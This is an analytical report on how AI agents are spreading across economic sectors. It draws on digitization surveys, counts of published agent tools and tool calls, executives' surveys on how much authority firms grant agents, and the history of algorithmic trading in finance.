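This correlation is strong but rests on only eight observations. With that few, ρ must reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the result falls just short. Some of the ranks also depend on small differences. If finance ranked ahead of professional services in AI use, ρ would fall to 0.68, and if retail ranked ahead of transportation in digital information, it would rise to 0.79. Adding education, which is near the top on both measures, and agriculture, which is near the bottom on both, raises ρ to 0.84.

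The same calculation with cloud services in 2017 gives 0.83. With so few sectors, the difference between 0.73 and 0.83 means little on its own, but it agrees with McElheran and colleagues' study of 447,000 firms, in which cloud use also predicted AI use better than digital records did.

Sectors' 2017 digitization ranking helps predict their AI use in 2025, and AI use in 2025 can't have caused digitization in 2017. But the reason for the correlation is unclear, because eight sectors are too few to separate the effect of digital records from that of model capability.

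### The sectors that don't fit

Manufacturing and retail account for 18 of the 22.5 points of squared difference. Manufacturing was well digitized in 2017 but now has below-average AI use. In the 2018 survey, however, McElheran and colleagues found that manufacturing and information tied for the highest AI use, at roughly 12 percent each. That survey's definition of AI included machine vision and automated guided vehicles, which suit factories. The AI that has spread since 2022 mostly handles text, and use has grown mainly in sectors that produce a lot of text.

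In 2017, fewer than 6 percent of firms in finance, insurance and real estate used AI, even though the sector ranked high in digitization. By May 2026, 33.9 percent of firms in finance and insurance did. The definitions of AI behind these figures differ too much to measure the growth, but finance clearly rose relative to other sectors. Digitization seems to have mattered only once there was a kind of AI that could do the work. A 2018 forecast based on digitization alone would have been wrong about finance for several years.

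Retail uses more AI than its digital records would suggest, the opposite of manufacturing. A likely reason is that much of this use needs no records. A shop can have a chatbot write its advertisements, for example, without connecting it to the shop's records. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 52 percent of firms using AI used it for sales and marketing, more than for any other business function.

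Construction seems to be only weak evidence against digitization as a predictor of AI adoption. It appears to trail badly in AI, although 66.9 percent of construction firms had digital information in 2017, compared with 75.2 percent in finance and 83.5 percent in the information sector. The gap with finance, about 8 points, is well beyond sampling error but modest, and construction was ahead of much of retail and transportation. However, because most sectors were bunched closely together, construction ranked only 18th out of the 23 industry groups that the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics lists, so it is barely out of place in the rank correlation.

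The evidence supports the second part better. Construction was already among the lowest users of AI in 2017, at roughly 4 percent. *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (2025), an analysis of the Census survey under its old wording, also found it lagging, as did the 2025–26 results and Eurostat's figures. Construction's gap was small in digital records but large in AI use, so digitization roughly predicts its position but not how far behind it would be.

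The explanation may lie in what the 2018 survey counted as digital. Zolas and colleagues report that construction firms most often held financial, personnel and marketing information digitally, all of which are office records. Records of the work on site, such as what the crew has finished and what the inspector found, belong under production. The survey also didn't measure whether software could operate any of the equipment. A bank's records, by contrast, are most of its business. Construction would probably have been much further behind on a measure that weighted records by their importance to the work.

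If we blame the measure whenever results don't fit the hypothesis, no survey could count as evidence against it. A fair test would score sectors on production records and means of action before looking at their AI use. The same survey's cloud figures provide a partial check. In 2017, 39.7 percent of construction firms bought cloud services, compared with 52.0 percent in finance and 65.7 percent in the information sector. This gap is wider than the one for digital records but much narrower than the gap in AI use that Eurostat found.

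### Adoption is a weak stand-in for influence

All of these results concern adoption, but a firm can adopt AI and see little effect from it. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of the firms used AI. Yet nine in ten executives reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

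Most of the 69 percent had probably given AI very little to decide. Firms usually delegate actions to save money, so if agents were taking a large share of the actions in most of these firms, more executives should have noticed lower costs or higher output. Still, a lack of effect on jobs and productivity doesn't prove a lack of influence. The wholesaler whose agent sets credit limits might not have cut any staff, and executives may overlook small gains. The survey also looks back from around the beginning of 2026, and agents have improved considerably since then. The executives predicted that AI would raise productivity by an average of 1.4 percent over the next three years.

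US data show a similar pattern. In a supplement to the Census survey from the winter of 2025–26, Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, and two thirds used it only to help staff with tasks. Tabarrok notes that 95.7 percent of firms in the same supplement reported that AI had not changed their total employment. The information sector was the only one where this share was below 92 percent. This is consistent with AI affecting the most digitized sector first, though a change in employment could have many causes besides agents.

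The supplement also provides some evidence against connection costs being the main barrier to adoption. According to the NC Department of Commerce, businesses with no plans to use AI most often said that it was not applicable to them, and next most often that they didn't know what it could do. Fewer cited technical readiness or cost. Most firms that did use AI had made no operational changes to support it. Most adoption therefore seems to involve little connection cost, so digitization is unlikely to predict adoption mainly by lowering that cost. The cost may matter more for agents that work inside a firm's systems.

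Better adoption surveys would help. The UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), published in October, covers the share of staff who use AI, how often they use it and how much the business spends on it. These measures could distinguish a firm that depends on AI from one where a single employee is trying it out, but they would not show who makes the decisions.

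In the US supplement, 10.1 percent of businesses using AI had used it to replace a task that an employee used to do, while 16.1 percent had used it to replace existing software or equipment. Agents may therefore be able to take over actions from conventional software, which would remove one obstacle to their influence in highly digitized sectors. However, the figures cover every kind of AI, so a firm that replaced one spam filter with another would also count.

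## Where do agents act rather than advise?

Agents take most of their actions in software development. Elsewhere they mainly look things up, draft and recommend, though developers have built many new tools for acting since MCP appeared. Most of the evidence comes from two studies published in early 2026. One examines the tools that developers publish for agents, and the other examines the tools that agents call. Both come closer to measuring influence than an adoption survey can, because they separate acting from advising.

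### A count of 177,436 tools

Stein collected 73,338 candidate MCP servers from GitHub, where programmers share code, and Smithery, a directory of such servers. Stein then removed duplicates, projects that no GitHub user had starred, and anything without clearly described tools. This left 19,388 servers offering 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled each tool as perception, reasoning or action. It also matched each tool to a kind of work. O\*NET's list of 18,796 tasks was too long for the model to process at once, so it chose first among 12 broad fields, then among narrower groups, and finally among individual tasks. Stein then linked the tasks to occupations and their O\*NET ratings. The model also labelled each server as narrow-purpose, such as one that works with a single company's API, or general-purpose, such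 as one that controls a web browser.

Many published tools may have no users, so Stein estimated use from downloads. The download counts came from npm and PyPI, two public software package libraries, and covered 3,854 of the servers. Each download counts as one use of every tool on the server. If a server has eight tools that edit files and two that read them, each download adds eight uses to the action total, even if the person who installed it only reads files. The download figures therefore show what people equipped their agents to do, which may differ a good deal from what the agents did.

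### Which fields have the tools?

| Field of work | Share of tools | Share of server downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Software and other IT | 67% | 90% |
| Business management, finance and customer service | 18% | 5% |
| Scientific research and technical analysis | 5% | 3% |
| Art, culture and religion | 3% | under 1% |
| Education, human resources and professional development | 1% | under 1% |
| Industry, logistics, health care, regulation, public safety and sustainability | 5% | 1% |

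*Figures from Stein.*

Software's lead is very large given that computer and mathematical occupations employ under 2 percent of the world's workers. This fits the hypothesis, but the lead could also exist because models are good at programming or because programmers build tools for themselves first. The last row of the table combines logistics with health care and regulation, where work mostly involves records, so it can't show whether agents reach offices before warehouses.

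The connection-cost argument doesn't easily explain why few people download servers for business tools, even though developers have published plenty of them. These connectors already exist, so the obstacle must lie elsewhere. Firms may still have to put their records in order, or they may not want an agent in their accounts. The download counts may also exaggerate the gap, because they miss connectors that a chatbot company hosts and an office worker can switch on with a click. In Smithery's usage counts, which include hosted servers, IT tools account for about 80 percent of use, compared with about 90 percent in the download counts, so the share for all other fields is twice as large.

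General-purpose tools are also a problem, because a browser tool tends to count as IT whatever the agent does in the browser. If a law firm's agent uses one to file a document with a court, the download still adds to software's total. Stein acknowledges that the method can't classify what agents do with such tools. The method also misses private tools. A bank has little reason to publish the server that connects an agent to its payment system, so public data probably understate agents in banks and hospitals more than in software.

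To check the model's labels, Stein had 14 people with graduate degrees in machine learning label 100 tools or servers each. They agreed with the model on the field of work for 78 percent of servers, but their agreement with one another was only 0.32 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For the labels of perception, reasoning and action, kappa was 0.7. The trend towards action is therefore more reliable than the breakdown by field, although software's lead is so large that mislabelling is unlikely to account for it.

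The earlier studies that Stein compiles allow a better comparison. In November 2025, computer and mathematical work made up 36 percent of conversations on Claude's chat site and 52 percent of use through its API. Office and administrative work made up 8 percent of chat and 15 percent of API use, while education made up 16 percent of chat and 4 percent of API use. The same company's models thus did relatively more programming and paperwork through the API. However, different people use the two products, and much API use involves no agent. For Comet, an agent that works through ordinary web pages, the computing share was only 30 percent, which suggests that software's dominance depends partly on the interface agents use.

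### From reading to acting

Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of tool use by Stein's measure. On servers published by registered companies, such as PayPal or Google, their share rose from 21 to 71 percent. Action tools make up only 36 percent of all published tools, compared with 51 percent for tools that just read, but people download action tools far more often.

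Much of the increase came from tools that let an agent control a browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools grew from 41 to 50 percent of downloads, and 94 percent of general-purpose server downloads included some ability to act. By contrast, 95 percent of perception tool downloads were for narrow-purpose tools. Agents mostly read through dedicated interfaces but increasingly act through general ones, including screens made for people. If that continues, a sector's APIs may come to matter less for acting than for reading.

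The rise from 27 to 65 percent also calls for some caution. MCP was new in November 2024, so the first figure reflects the choices of a small group of early users. Monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. A popular browser server with many separate tools for clicking and typing would also add several action uses with every download. "Action" also covers a lot of routine work. Editing a file and running code both count, though neither necessarily changes anything outside the programmer's own computer.

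Connectors are also getting easier to write. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6 percent of new servers in January 2025 and 62 percent in February 2026. The test could overcount, because a single configuration file for an AI coding tool was enough, but it also missed any help that left no trace. If agents can write their own connectors, one part of the work of connecting them decreases in every sector, which should reduce the advantage of sectors that already had connectors.

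### Do the actions matter?

Most action tools support occupations with medium stakes, such as systems administration. Stein found that an occupation's stakes, meaning how much its decisions matter, explain only about 3 percent of the variation in the number of action tools. High stakes don't seem to have deterred developers, at least from publishing tools. However, the calculation leaves out occupations with no agent tools. Nearly all of these involve little computer work, and they are where machine access should matter most.

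High-stakes occupations in finance have many more action tools than the overall pattern predicts. The number of MCP servers that can make payments rose 34-fold, from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, roughly keeping pace with the 36-fold growth in public agent tools of all kinds over the same period. Stein also found a trend towards tools for paying in cryptocurrency. This fits the hypothesis rather well, because software can operate a crypto wallet without a bank's approval.

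Even in high-stakes occupations, the tools usually handle the less important parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorize prescriptions. There are public servers for medication management, tax filing and drone navigation, but Stein found few high-stakes tools outside finance that companies had officially published.

### What agents do with their tools

Anthropic studied what agents did, rather than what published tools would let them do, in a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its API in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude read each call in context and estimated its risk, its autonomy and whether a human was involved. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. The software company Cosmic read the other shares off Anthropic's chart and lists back-office automation at 9.1 percent, marketing at 4.4, sales at 4.3 and finance and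 accounting at 4.0.

Software's share is much smaller here than in the download data, but it probably still overstates software's influence. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls in one job because each file edit is a separate call, while an agent that approves a loan might need three.

About 80 percent of calls came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73 percent seemed to have a human involved in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, since Claude sometimes saw a human where there was none. But a customer's staff may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. Only 0.8 percent of actions, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Those actions could matter more than the other 990,000 combined, or they could all be harmless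 emails. The study doesn't show which is true, partly because some of the riskiest-looking calls were probably tests. Anthropic couldn't tell, for example, whether the cryptocurrency trades that Claude ordered were ever executed.

People were less involved in more complex tasks. Claude detected human involvement in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds, and complex tasks may also come from more experienced users.

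Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, so it can see more closely how people's use changes with experience. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newer users, so they were still paying attention but had moved from approving actions in advance to stepping in when something went wrong. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work, the top 0.1 percent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew smoothly across model releases, which is hard to explain by capability alone.

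Later data show the same pattern. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coding tasks were still moving from chat to more automated work through the API. The June edition rated Claude's autonomy, or how much it decided by itself, from 1 to 5. Autonomy was higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, for 26 of 31 kinds of output. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when doing the same tasks. A blog post typically took 13 rounds of conversation in chat or Cowork but a single prompt in Claude Code. The difference in autonomy shrank but remained when the products ran on the same model.

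So the same model can advise in one product and act in another, on the same kind of task. This counts against any theory in which capability alone determines what agents do. It doesn't clearly show that access is the explanation either, because Claude Code also differs from chat in its tools, its settings and its users' habits. In office work, agents still seem mostly to produce documents such as reports, and someone else usually decides what to do with those. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work* describes an analysis of 1.2 million Cowork sessions from May 2026, in which people most often used the agent for jobs such as reports, checklists and presentations.

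### Access and permission

Access to systems and permission from management (delegated authority) can each limit what an agent does. Suppose a wholesaler's systems would allow an agent to carry out 60 percent of the company's consequential actions, but management permits only 2 percent. Connecting more systems wouldn't increase the agent's share. If a builder's management would permit 30 percent but its software can carry out only 5 percent, the agent could do more only if the software were better connected.

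Large American companies that deal in goods look more like this wholesaler. In May 2026, the trade publication PYMNTS asked 60 senior technology executives at firms with at least $1 billion in annual revenue how much authority they would grant an AI agent today (*Wholesale Writes the AI Playbook*, 2026).

| Would grant an agent today | Wholesale and distribution | Retail | Construction and manufacturing |
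|---|---|---|---|
| No access | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Look-up access only | 100% | 90% | 85% |
| Some actions, with human approval | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Full autonomy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The wholesalers used AI for more tasks than the other two groups, including drafting contracts and monitoring security, but none would let an agent act. Restricting agents to look-ups also appears to rule out trivial actions that a clerk could undo in a minute, so the harm a mistake could do is a poor explanation for the limit. PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* calls the limit "a governance decision, not a capability one".

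The survey doesn't fully support that conclusion. Using AI for many tasks doesn't prove that a firm's ordering and payment systems would accept an agent's instructions, and a firm that doesn't intend to let agents act has no reason to find out. A lack of permission can therefore hold back access. Access can also affect permission, since managers have more reason to trust an agent when they can log and undo what it does. The two are hard to separate even in software. When Anthropic examined why Claude Code stopped working of its own accord, 12 percent of the stops were to ask for missing credentials or access and 11 percent were to get approval, but credentials can be missing because someone decided not to grant them or forgot to.

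An older survey, PYMNTS's *Half of Automated Firms Move Fast on Agentic AI*, shows both limits. By August 2025, 25 percent of the most highly automated product departments were using agents, compared with none of those with low automation, as the access hypothesis predicts. But 98 percent of product leaders were not ready to give agents access to core systems. Automation seems to have helped bring agents into firms, but not into their most important decisions.

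When PYMNTS asked executives about barriers to AI in general, they talked more about access. In *Financial Services Pulls Ahead in the Enterprise AI Race* (2026), 30 percent of finance executives named data quality, the most common obstacle in that sector. In health care, data quality and connecting separate systems tied at 30 percent each. Each sector had 20 firms, so 30 percent is six executives. Access may be the first obstacle a firm meets, and permission may become the tighter limit once the firm wants an agent to do more than read.

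Differences within firms somewhat strengthen the case that permission matters. PYMNTS's *The Enterprise AI Payback Curve* (2026) reports that nine in ten large financial firms had deployed new AI tools widely in payments and finance by June 2026. Most firms in every sector surveyed were still exploring such tools in risk and compliance and in human resources. Large companies surely keep their personnel and compliance records on computers, so a lack of digital records can't be the main reason for the slower adoption. PYMNTS points to the high stakes and the need for oversight. Deploying AI isn't the same as letting it act, but a firm that hesitates to deploy it in human resources is unlikely to let it make hiring decisions.

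### Is practice ahead of policy?

The survey of goods firms included only 20 wholesalers. Even if they were a random sample, their unanimous answer would be compatible with about 14 percent of such firms allowing agents to do more. The three groups differ by only one to three firms, which is too few to interpret. PYMNTS also asked executives what access they would grant, but its *AI Connects B2B Firms’ 3 Biggest Challenges* later described the answer as the access that agents currently receive. Executives may not know what every team has set up, since a programmer can turn off the approval step in Claude Code without asking them.

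Stated policy can also change quickly. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Breaks Out of the Sandbox* (2026) found that the share of chief product officers who refused to give agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3 percent in August 2025 to 63.3 percent in November. If policy moved that fast, a survey from May 2026 may already be out of date. But a drop of 35 points in three months could also mean that such answers are not very reliable. By November, 19.4 percent of goods firms were piloting or using agents, and PYMNTS's *1 in 4 S&P 500 Companies Can Now Prove AI Pays* reports that these deployments were mainly in supply chains, procurement and logistics. That is hard to reconcile with the near-unanimous answers in the May survey, unless the agents could only look things up or the technology executives were stricter than their colleagues in product departments.

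Some firms let agents act. The PYMNTS article on companies' distrust of AI's actions also cites firms whose agents can act autonomously and that have automated up to 95 percent of their work collecting customer payments. Anthropic's data on tool calls includes many actions with no apparent human involvement. Large goods firms may lag behind smaller, more technical firms, which a survey limited to billion-dollar companies would miss.

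For core commercial decisions at large goods firms, permission probably limits agents more than access does at the moment, but that doesn't mean access is a poor predictor across sectors. The percentages in the November survey imply that seven of 13 technology firms and eight of 16 services firms were willing to give agents some autonomy, compared with about seven of 31 goods firms. The samples are tiny, but willingness was greatest in the sector with the most machine access. Access and permission may well rise together, perhaps because people who work with software all day trust it more.

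If people give agents more permission as they gain experience, as seems to happen in Claude Code, early access could matter even where permission is the immediate limit. People in sectors where agents are easy to connect will start using them sooner and have more time to learn when to let them work unsupervised. How fast this will happen outside programming is uncertain, because programmers can test an agent's code by running it, and few other professions have such a quick check.

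## What does finance show?

Stock exchanges let computers use their workflows, read their records and take actions long before language models existed. Conventional programs later took over a large part of trading, but AI agents have taken over very little of it so far. Finance is therefore good evidence that machine access leads to automated action, but much weaker evidence that AI agents will take those actions.

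### From the trading floor to the order book

In 1975, a small investor bought shares by placing an order at a branch of a brokerage firm. The branch sent the order to the firm's trading desk, which sent it to the firm's broker on the floor of the exchange. This took between several minutes and an hour, according to a 1994 US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) report quoted in Third Way's *The Need For Speed*. At the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), the broker then dealt with other brokers or with the specialist, a dealer who ran the market in that stock. The specialist announced the best prices and completed most trades by hand.

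Large orders took more skill. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2008) gives the example of a pension fund that wants to buy 30,000 shares of IBM. The fund might hire a floor broker to stand at the IBM post and buy a little at a time over the day to avoid pushing up the price.

An electronic order book is a list of standing orders kept on a computer. Suppose it contains offers to sell 300 shares at $50.02 and 500 shares at $50.03, and someone sends an order to buy 400 shares at up to $50.03. The exchange's software fills the order from the cheapest offer first, so the buyer gets 300 shares at $50.02 and 100 at $50.03. The remaining 400 shares at $50.03 stay in the book, and the software publishes the new best price.

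For a program, the order book is the record, the matching rules are the workflow, and an order message is the way to act. A program that receives live prices and can send orders can do the floor broker's job for the pension fund without anyone retyping information between steps. It reads the book, buys 200 shares, checks how the price reacts and calculates how many to buy next. If the price rises above its unfilled orders, it cancels them and tries again later.

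### A natural experiment with live prices

The NYSE opened these layers at different times, so we can see the effect of one of them. At the start of 2003, traders could already send orders electronically through the SuperDOT system, but clerks on the floor still typed in the best prices, working from open to close and barely keeping up. If the specialist hadn't updated a price, backup software did so after 30 seconds, so a program could send an order at once but might be relying on a price half a minute old.

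The exchange then introduced "autoquote", software that published a new best price whenever the order book changed, to free specialists and clerks to offer a new kind of quote for large blocks of shares. The new quote failed and the exchange dropped it in 2005, but it kept autoquote. The NYSE hadn't opened its prices to attract algorithms and, if anything, hoped the new quote would win back some of the business it had lost to them.

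Autoquote arrived in stages. Six heavily traded stocks got it on 29 January 2003, more than 200 others followed over the next two months, and the rest got it on 27 May. Hendershott and colleagues tracked 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003. During the rollout, they could compare stocks that had autoquote with stocks that didn't have it yet. They couldn't see which orders came from algorithms, so they counted electronic messages (orders, cancellations and trade reports) relative to the dollar value of trading.

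Their main equation was

Lᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βAᵢₜ + δXᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where L measures how costly it is to trade stock i on day t, A measures algorithmic trading, and X covers other influences, such as volatility. The term αᵢ absorbs lasting differences between stocks, γₜ absorbs anything that affected the whole market that day, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. Algorithms may simply prefer stocks that are cheap to trade, so a correlation between A and L would prove little. Hendershott and colleagues therefore used only the part of A that the arrival of autoquote could predict, a method called instrumental variables.

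In the most active fifth of stocks, message traffic rose by about 50 percent as autoquote arrived. People could hardly have changed their behaviour that much, so most of the extra messages probably came from programs. In the largest fifth of stocks, the quoted half-spread (half the gap between the best buying and selling prices) narrowed by 0.50 basis points, or hundredths of a percent, which was about a tenth of its average. The cost traders actually paid fell by only 0.17 basis points, or about $24 on a $1.4 million order. The study's final version came out in 2011. Its abstract also reports narrower spreads, particularly for large stocks, and is reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011).

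Specialists took part in a smaller share of trading in the largest stocks after the change. Other traders who posted prices seem to have gained at the specialists' expense, though the data don't identify these traders. Those who posted prices also earned more per trade, which surprised the researchers. Hendershott and colleagues suggest that few firms had good algorithms ready and that new ones took time to build. Firms that had already paid for the software would then have had a head start.

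Autoquote opened a record to programs that already had a lever. They could send orders, and another facility automatically executed those of up to 1,099 shares. But they lacked a current price, and they acted more once they had it. This fits the argument about the scarcest layer, even though the missing layer here was only information.

However, Autoquote explains only a modest part of the rise of algorithmic trading. Messages about the largest stocks grew about sevenfold, from about 35 a minute in early 2001 to about 250 at the end of 2005. Many messages only cancel earlier orders, so a 50 percent increase in messages doesn't mean that programs made 50 percent more trades. The exchange also favoured active stocks and specialists who were receptive to new technology when it chose the early stocks, though comparing each stock with itself over time removes any differences between stocks that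 stayed constant.

The trading cost estimates are less secure than the message counts. A standard test of how well autoquote predicted algorithmic trading gave values between 5.9 and 7.3, and economists often look for at least 10. Hendershott and colleagues did not consider the lower values a problem. They found no clear effect of algorithmic trading on spreads for the smaller three fifths of stocks, perhaps because most small stocks got autoquote on the same final day.

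At the end of 2006, the NYSE automated trading much further with its Hybrid Market, which let computers complete more trades without a specialist. The time to execute an order at the best available price fell from 10 seconds to less than one. *Automation, speed, and stock market quality* (Hendershott and Moulton, 2011) found that this time the cost of trading rose, although prices became more efficient. The two reforms had opposite effects on spreads, but trading became more automated after both. The floor's share of NYSE trading fell from more than half in early 1999 to less than a tenth by the middle of 2007.

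### Shares, currencies and bonds

If access drives automation, markets that opened to programs earlier should have automated earlier. Share trading fits this prediction well. Hendershott and colleagues cite an estimate from 2007 that algorithms handled a third of US share trading, up from almost nothing ten years before, and a forecast that they would handle half by 2010.

Currencies are a more revealing case because the market was digitized before software could generally trade in it. Banks began trading currencies with one another through electronic brokers in the early 1990s, but for about a decade a dealer generally had to key in each trade at a terminal. Algorithmic trading took off after EBS, one of the main brokers, let customers' programs connect directly in the early 2000s. The market would have scored highly on a survey of digital records both before and after that change.

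Corporate bonds moved to electronic trading later than shares. A company usually has one main class of shares but can have dozens of bonds, many of which go days without a trade. Customers traditionally phoned several dealers for a price. Electronic platforms replaced some of these calls with auctions that send one request to many dealers at once. *Click or Call?* (Hendershott and Madhavan, 2012) compares the two methods. Dealers' programs can answer small requests for frequently traded bonds, but large trades in rarely traded ones still tend to need a conversation.

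Ranking the markets by automation therefore gives roughly the same order as ranking them by access, as long as access means a connection that programs can use. Published estimates define electronic and algorithmic trading differently for each market, so they are better for ranking the markets than for measuring the gaps between them. Another explanation for the ranking is that shares and major currencies are standardized and trade in enormous volumes, which spreads the cost of building an algorithm over many more trades.

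Every stock on the NYSE eventually got the same autoquote software, so comparing them holds access constant, but autoquote was more closely linked to message traffic in large stocks than in small ones. The international study *Algorithmic trading and market quality* (2021) also found that algorithmic trading improved market quality more in large stocks. Access made automation possible, but trading volume probably determined where it was most worthwhile, as the cost model predicts.

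### Two accidents and the rules that followed

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. US regulators later traced it to a large investor using an algorithm to sell about $4 billion of stock index futures when traders were already nervous. The algorithm adjusted its selling speed to recent trading volume, regardless of price. When other programs began rapidly buying and reselling the same contracts, volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster. Heavy trading usually means buyers are easy to find, but the regulators' preliminary review indicated that this was not necessarily true that day, according to Benefits Canada.

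Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost about $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. Its staff had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained old code, and launching the new system accidentally reactivated it. The old code no longer recognized when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. The loss nearly destroyed the company, and a clerk checking the trades at lunchtime would have found the error too late to prevent it.

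US regulators responded to the flash crash by limiting how far a share's price can move in a few minutes and pausing trading when it reaches the limit. Jones (2013), in *What do we know about high frequency trading*, reviews these measures and argues that regulators also need a single record that tracks every order to enforce the rules. He opposes some stronger remedies, such as forcing traders to leave orders open for a minimum time, which he argues would discourage them from posting prices.

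A separate SEC rule, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers to automatically check orders before they reach an exchange and block any that exceed a credit limit or appear to be mistakes. This rule already applied to Knight, and the SEC fined the company $12 million in 2013 for inadequate controls. In 2014, partly because of Knight's failure, the SEC also began requiring exchanges and other key trading systems to test their software and plan for breakdowns.

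None of these rules puts a person back between the program and the market. In the cost model, price limits reduce the loss from an error (L), and automatic checks lower the cost of looking for errors (m). Both work because the market is digital enough for software to inspect an order before it takes effect.

### What AI agents do in finance now

AI agents have entered finance mainly as advisers and office assistants. Even the fast-growing use that Anthropic calls "automated trading and market ops" consists largely of advice. The examples given are monitoring markets or positions, proposing investments and informing traders. They do not include placing orders, although the category also covers unspecified related tasks.

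The best figures on how much authority firms give agents come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 completed the full survey, including the questions on agents.

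| Use of AI agents | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Have deployed agents | 80% |
| Use them to support decisions | 80% |
| Let them carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Let them act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Let them start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |
| Use them for automated customer communications | 16% |
| Use them, or plan to within a year, for automated customer communications | 34% |
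| Use them, or plan to within a year, for trades, payments or approving customer outcomes | at most 9% for each |

*Figures from DIGIT. The categories overlap.*

Nearly half of the firms let agents take some actions, so finance now uses AI for more than advice. But the most common agents are for coding and office productivity, and the 2 percent figure represents only two of the 105 firms. Agents probably take a very small share of the sector's consequential actions.

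The sample may make finance look more advanced than it is. According to the UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, 21 percent of finance and real estate firms had adopted AI in early 2025, compared with around 75 percent in the regulators' 2024 survey. The survey's respondents evidently aren't typical of the sector, probably because more of them are large firms. Small traders could also be bolder than banks in using agents. One of the public tools in Stein's data lets agents trade through MetaTrader, a platform popular with individual investors, and most of the tool's downloads came from Cyprus.

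By contrast, a US report from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organization, found that 62 percent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 percent of those firms gave them autonomy, according to CIO Dive. Much of the gap could come from different definitions of "autonomy". If an agent that moves files within preset rules counted as autonomous, the British figure would also be many times higher than 2 percent.

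The previous British survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), can't show whether autonomy is growing because it counted uses of AI rather than firms. It found some automated decision-making in 55 percent of uses but full autonomy in only 2 percent. That 2 percent isn't comparable with the later survey's 2 percent. The 2024 survey covered all kinds of AI, including the statistical models that banks have long used to score borrowers, so automated decisions in finance don't depend on agents.

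Access to digital records makes it hard to explain why financial firms use AI more for some tasks than others. PYMNTS's *Financial Firms Put AI to Work Across 27 Tasks, Study Finds* (2026) reports that 65 percent of the large US financial firms it surveyed used AI to work out when to record revenue, and 60 percent used it to assess credit risk. Only 20 percent used it to verify customers' identities, even though banks have digital records for all three tasks. PYMNTS suggests that AI spreads fastest where rules are clear and firms can check the results. The survey included about 20 financial firms, so the gap between credit risk and identity checks is about eight firms.

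A credit assessment can amount to a decision, as in the SCHUFA case. The small share of British firms planning to let agents approve customer outcomes could therefore understate agents' influence on who gets a loan.

Insurance claims pose a further obstacle because they depend on facts outside the insurer's own records. The policy and the payment system may be fully digital, but the insurer also needs to know what happened when a pipe burst in a customer's kitchen. A language model can read the customer's photographs and the plumber's estimate but still be unable to tell whether the damage happened as described. An agent may be useful for assembling the file long before an insurer trusts it to approve the payment.

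Trading firms are also cautious about agents. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times. Citadel and Bridgewater are still expanding their use of AI in research and operations, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*. In St. Clair's *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (2026), traders cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Traders have an interest in believing this, but their employers' current policies are consistent with it.

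Financial firms have let conventional algorithms place orders without individual approval for decades. These algorithms are hard for an AI agent to beat at that job. An execution algorithm can respond in a fraction of a millisecond at almost no cost, while a language model may need seconds. A firm can also test a fixed algorithm on years of past prices and know roughly what it will do, whereas an agent might take a step that nobody thought to test. Agents have a better chance in work that conventional software does badly, such as reading company news or designing a strategy. Stein notes that they can adapt a trading strategy more readily than older, narrower software can.

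### What still holds agents back

Rules about who is responsible now limit agents in finance more than missing connections do. A firm needs a regulator's authorisation to accept deposits or sell insurance, and it remains responsible for that work when software does it. In Britain, named senior managers also answer to regulators for their part of the business. If an agent sells a pensioner an unsuitable investment, the firm may have to compensate the customer, and one of its managers may have to explain why the agent was allowed to sell it.

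Capital rules add a less obvious cost. Banks must fund themselves partly with shareholders' money so they can absorb losses, including those from failed systems. An agent that makes rare but very large errors could therefore be too risky for a bank even if it saves money in an average year.

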